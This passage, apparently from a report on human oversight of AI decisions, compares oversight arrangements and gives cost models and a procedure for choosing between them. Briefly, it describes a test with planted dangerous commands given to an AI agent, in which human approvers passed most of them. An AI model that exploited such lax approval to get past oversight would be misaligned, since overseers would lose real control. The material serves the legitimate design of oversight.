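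Utah has some of these elements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can grant an agreement only together with the agency that regulates the field. Agreements expire, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outsiders will evaluate the new pilots. But the medical board could only recommend a suspension, so an institution that reviews a system can have as little power over it as a clinician who reviews a prescription after the patient has used it.

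## What the cases share and how to choose a configuration

The table compares the nine cases. Some cells are approximate, because several cases cover more than one arrangement.

| Case | Group and role | Human time per decision | Delay | Independent judgments? | Who can stop the action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Individual experts and councils; machines confirm or advise | One or two readings of about a minute, sometimes a panel | Until the last reading | Often, but panels confer | The human readers | Strong: a randomised trial and large simulations |
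| AI and a human tie-breaker | Individual experts; machines confirm | 1.2 to 1.5 judgments | A second judgment if the first two differ | Yes | The tie-breaker, in disputed cases | Moderate: recorded choices, no live trial |
| Clinicians in Nairobi | Individual expert; machines check but cannot block | Reading an alert | About three seconds | Only the clinician's first entry | The clinician | Strong on records, weak on patients' health |
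| One user and an AI agent | Individual user; humans confirm | Seconds | Until the user responds | No | The user | Moderate: one large test with planted commands |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Council; humans confirm after the fact | A panel of five, then the full Board | Up to 90 days | No | The Board, but only afterwards | Weak: counts without a comparison group |
| Community Notes | Crowd; humans confirm | About 300 ratings per published AI note | About six hours | Mostly | Raters on either side | Strong on ratings, weak on accuracy |
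| Galaxy Zoo and preference training | Crowd; humans advise | From no votes to a few dozen | None once the model is trained | Yes | None of the raters | Moderate: tests against votes, not the truth |
| Radiologists as a swarm | Swarm; humans advise, and decide uncertain cases | Six or seven people for up to a minute | Until everyone is free at once | Only the first answers | The swarm, in uncertain cases | Weak: 50 X-rays |
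| EU biometric checks and Utah's prescribing | Individual experts; humans confirm | Two checks per match; one review per prescription at first | Until the checks are done | Not required | Either verifier; the physician, for the first 100 patients | Weak: few published results |

### Patterns and exceptions

Involving more people usually takes longer, but the time depends largely on whether they have to confer. Hundreds of people may rate a Community Note, and the typical verdict still arrives within hours. Five members of the Oversight Board can take three months because they have to agree on a text.

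The largest savings of human time came from choosing which cases people see. In Sweden, an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, which cut readings by 44%. A sandbox reduced the share of agent actions that needed approval to 7.2%. The designers of such filters have a great deal of power, but the grid has no role for them. Galaxy Zoo's filter removed images that contained gravitational lenses, and the volunteers could not object because they never saw those images.

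The power to stop an action also does not reliably show how much people influence the outcome. Claude Code users can refuse any request but approve 97% of them. Galaxy Zoo's whole catalogue depends on votes from volunteers who cannot block any classification.

The evidence is best where later events show whether a decision was correct. A missed cancer eventually causes symptoms, so a screening programme can find out which reader was right, but no similar event reveals that Meta wrongly removed a post. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, avoid this problem because the testers already know the right answer.

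### A procedure for choosing

1. Exclude what the law or the deadline rules out. Once the EU's rule applies, a stadium will need two people to confirm a face match, however good one of them is. A committee that meets weekly cannot approve an agent's commands.
2. Ask whether anyone can undo an error. If so, people can review decisions afterwards or check a sample. If not, somebody needs the power to stop the action before it takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also ask how likely someone is to detect an error before it does harm. A reversible mistake that nobody notices can do as much damage as an irreversible one.
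3. Measure the accuracy of the people and the AI separately, on the same cases.
4. Measure how often they fail together. This includes people failing with one another, as well as with the AI.
5. Put a price on human time and on each kind of error.
6. Pilot the cheapest option that keeps each kind of error within an acceptable limit.
7. Review the choice whenever the model or the workload changes. Gaube and colleagues separate people who correct single outputs from people who watch the results in aggregate. Only the second group is likely to notice that a model is slowly getting worse.

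For the measurements in steps 3 and 4, the bank could take 500 past loans whose outcome it knows. Two officers would judge each file separately, and the model would score the same files. If each officer is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4% of the files, or 20 of them. If both are wrong on 55, they share a blind spot, and adding more officers will help much less than their individual accuracy suggests. (This test leaves out applicants whom the bank refused.)

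The AI that does best on all 500 files may be the wrong one to use. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who decide case by case whether to hand a decision to an AI without reviewing its answer. Suppose half of the applicants are self-employed, and an officer judges them correctly 88% of the time. She hands the salaried applicants' files to a model.

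| | Right on salaried applicants | Right on self-employed applicants | Model alone | Officer and model together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 85% | 86.5% |
| Model B | 92% | 70% | 81% | 90% |

Model B is worse overall but better on the cases people would hand over to it. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best model for such a division of work is computationally hard in general. A developer can instead keep retraining the model on the cases that people hand over. In the researchers' simulations, this often worked well but did not always find the best model.

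### How costly an error has to be

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. Each human judgment costs *c*, each error costs *E*, and running the AI costs nothing. The average cost of a decision is the number of human judgments times *c*, plus the error rate times *E*.

The table compares three options under two assumptions. The first is that all errors are independent. The second is that every person fails on the same 10% of cases but is still right 80% of the time overall.

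| | Human judgments per case | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| AI and a human tie-breaker | 1.29 | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| Majority vote of nine people, all polled | 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

With independent errors, the tie-breaker design costs 1.29*c* more per case than the AI alone and prevents 6.2 errors per 100 cases. It pays for itself when 0.062*E* exceeds 1.29*c*, that is, when an error costs more than about 21*c*. The nine-person vote needs another 7.71 judgments per case and prevents a further 6.84 errors per 100 cases, so it beats the tie-breaker when an error costs more than 7.71*c* / 0.0684, or about 113*c*. If a judgment costs the bank €10, these thresholds are about €210 and €1,130.

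To be right 80% of the time overall despite the shared blind spot, people have to be right on 88.9% of the cases outside it (0.80 / 0.90).

- The tie-breaker design is right on 95.8% of those remaining cases. It is wrong on every case in the blind spot, because even if the AI is right, the second person repeats the first one's mistake. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.958, or 86.2%.
- The nine-person vote is right on 99.9% of the remaining cases and also wrong on the whole blind spot. Its accuracy is 89.9%, and no number of extra voters could raise it above 90%.

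The tie-breaker design now prevents only 1.22 errors per 100 cases compared with the AI alone, so the first threshold rises to 1.29*c* / 0.0122, or about 105*c*. The second rises to 7.71*c* / 0.0365, or about 210*c*. At €10 a judgment, an organisation that wrongly assumed independence would start paying for tie-breakers when an error cost €210, but they would not be worth the money until an error cost about €1,050.

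This calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the blind spot. If the AI also failed on all of those cases, the first threshold would be only about 39*c*, because people do the most harm when they jointly overrule an AI that is right, and they can't do that where the AI is also wrong. The bank therefore needs to know which was right when the people and the AI disagreed, as well as how often both failed together.

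With independent errors, seven voters would overtake the tie-breaker at about 104*c*, slightly sooner than nine would. Asking nine voters one at a time and stopping once five agreed would lower their threshold to about 72*c*. Showing one person the AI's advice is never worthwhile on these figures, because the advised person costs more than the AI alone and is less accurate.

Giving every error the same weight is also too simple, because false positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. In the earlier loan example, having the officer confirm refusals leads to 45 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 175 when the officer confirms loans. But confirming loans leads to 32 fewer defaults and 162 more unfair refusals, so it does less harm overall if a default is more than about five times as harmful as an unfair refusal.

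Officer time adds to the difference, since there are 830 loans to confirm but only 170 refusals. The bank bears the cost of a default, while most of the harm of a refusal falls on the applicant, so a calculation that counts only the bank's losses will favour refusing people.

### How large a pilot has to be

A pilot should measure how often the chosen arrangement makes a mistake when nobody reviews the result. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for systems in which one AI proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is high enough, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the first AI tries again, and a human expert takes over after a fixed number of failed attempts.

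Before launch, experts judge a sample of the answers the system would have released. The method uses their verdicts to test many combinations of minimum score and number of attempts. It keeps only the combinations with good statistical evidence that errors among released answers stay below a chosen limit, then picks the one that seems to automate the most work.

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports with an error limit of 5%. As experts checked more pilot answers, the share of questions the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

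Their test also shows roughly how many answers experts need to check in a pilot. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of released answers are wrong, experts must check 59 answers without finding an error, or 93 if they find one. If an organisation tests ten rules and divides the permitted risk of a false approval equally among them, it needs 104 answers without an error before it can approve the first rule. Trying many configurations on one small pilot and keeping the one that scores best is risky because it may have done well by luck.

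The guarantee holds only while the AI and the kind of work stay the same. It also assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. If the experts share a blind spot, wrong answers that look right to them will pass the pilot.

### Published methods for choosing

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) choose a configuration for each case based on how confident the AI is. In July 2024, they paid 1,501 members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, with GPT-4o's estimate and a link to a Google search on the screen.

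For each estimate *x* that GPT-4o gave of the chance that a statement was true, the researchers measured how often people were right, *V*(*x*). They compared this with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. When the estimate was 50%, following the AI would have been right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI because they trusted their own conclusions too much.

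The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those high-confidence cases and give people the rest. The researchers tested this prediction on new participants that September. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they also used the 2024 results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026.

| Who decides | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
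| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | Not reported |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | Not reported |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's estimate on their share added almost nothing. With the newer model, people would receive 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

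Even the newer model's errors may be overstated. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the cases in which it disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. An organisation that measures accuracy against old decisions could easily have the same problem.

The study also tested combining people's answers with the AI's estimates statistically, which reached 75.3% accuracy, barely above the best policy. But these people had already seen the AI's estimate, so the result does not show what an independent judgment would add. No policy involved a second person, either. If all errors were independent, a human tie-breaker would bring accuracy to about 79%. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The design would also need 1.4 human judgments per statement instead of less than 0.5.

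Cases can be divided by rules that people set in advance, as well as by the AI's confidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 online workers choose keywords to mark where a content-moderation model was reliable. The model could then act only on comments that contained one of those keywords. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, this combination was more precise than either the model or the keywords alone. When it had been trained on other data, adding the keywords improved the model, but the keywords alone still did better.

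Amin and colleagues choose by how much of the AI's information the person already has. In their model of correlation neglect, the strength of the AI is the precision of its information, as a multiple of the person's. If the person's own information is worth as much as general background knowledge, their formulas give these ranges:

| Share of the AI's information that the person already has | Person should decide alone | AI should advise | AI should decide alone |
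|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Up to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

This contradicts the fact-checking experiment's advice to show people the AI's estimate in every case they handle. The two can be reconciled because Agarwal and colleagues assume that only the AI's stated probability affects how well people do, and acknowledge that this assumption usually fails when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In their experiment, people's assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20). Assessments from two radiologists' tools that read the same X-ray could overlap far more. The Bayesian model is harder to apply because nobody has yet measured this overlap in a real workplace.

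Risk-tier frameworks start from the stakes instead. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate how much the AI's output influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be, then combine the two ratings into a level of risk. At low to medium risk, the AI acts and people monitor it. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves each output. At high risk, the person decides and the AI only provides support. In this report's terms, as risk rises, oversight moves from a possible veto to "humans confirm" and then to "machines advise".

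The paper's worked example rates bank loans as high risk, so a loan officer has the final say, although elsewhere the paper places credit approval one level lower. An accuracy-based method could let the AI decide the same loan whenever it is confident. The tiers do not account for whether the officer is more accurate than the model or would notice its mistakes, so they can assign a human to exactly the decisions that the model would make better. The ratings are also somewhat circular, since the AI's influence depends partly on the role that the organisation gives it.

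Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks by risk and complexity. For intermediate risk, they cite Dai and Singh's finding that avoiding AI altogether is sometimes best. But that finding concerns patients with an intermediate chance of illness, whose diagnoses are the most uncertain, whereas Afroogh and colleagues define risk as the harm an error would do. A diagnosis can be very uncertain even when the possible illness is trivial. Afroogh and colleagues also hold that people should never work entirely without AI, which conflicts with the finding they cite.

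These methods are more useful together than any one is alone. The stakes can determine which actions somebody must be able to stop, in steps 1 and 2 of the procedure. Who should decide depends on measured accuracy and overlap, not on the stakes.

### What expected cost leaves out

A court or a public agency may owe people a decision by someone who can answer for it, even if software would be right more often. Expected cost cannot measure the value of that accountability, but it can show how many more errors to expect. In the fact-checking experiment, letting people make every final decision lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 72.3%, or 26 more errors per 1,000 statements. With the newer model, the predicted increase is 37 per 1,000. Requiring a human decision adds little accountability if the person only signs what the software proposes. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility without the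 ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

Appeals also take human time, which is easy to leave out of an estimate. A fair appeal needs someone who has not yet judged the case, and that person needs to see the reasons for the original decision. In a small clinic, the tie-breaker design may already have used both qualified doctors on the disputed cases, which are the most likely to be appealed. A nine-person vote produces a tally but doesn't explain the decision. An organisation that must offer appeals should therefore keep at least one expert out of the original decision and record why the others decided as they did.

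Rare catastrophes can make the calculation misleading. Suppose an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 decisions, and the damage costs ten million times as much as a human judgment. This adds 100*c* to the average cost of a decision, far more than the 1.29*c* for a tie-breaker. Yet a pilot of 1,000 decisions has a 99% chance of containing no such mistake. Even 100,000 decisions without one would be consistent with a rate of up to three in 100,000.

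Adding a person is not a reliable remedy, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Limiting the damage any single decision can do, whoever makes it, is safer. For example, a bank can cap the size of automated loans, and a programmer can block an agent from accessing the only copy of a file.
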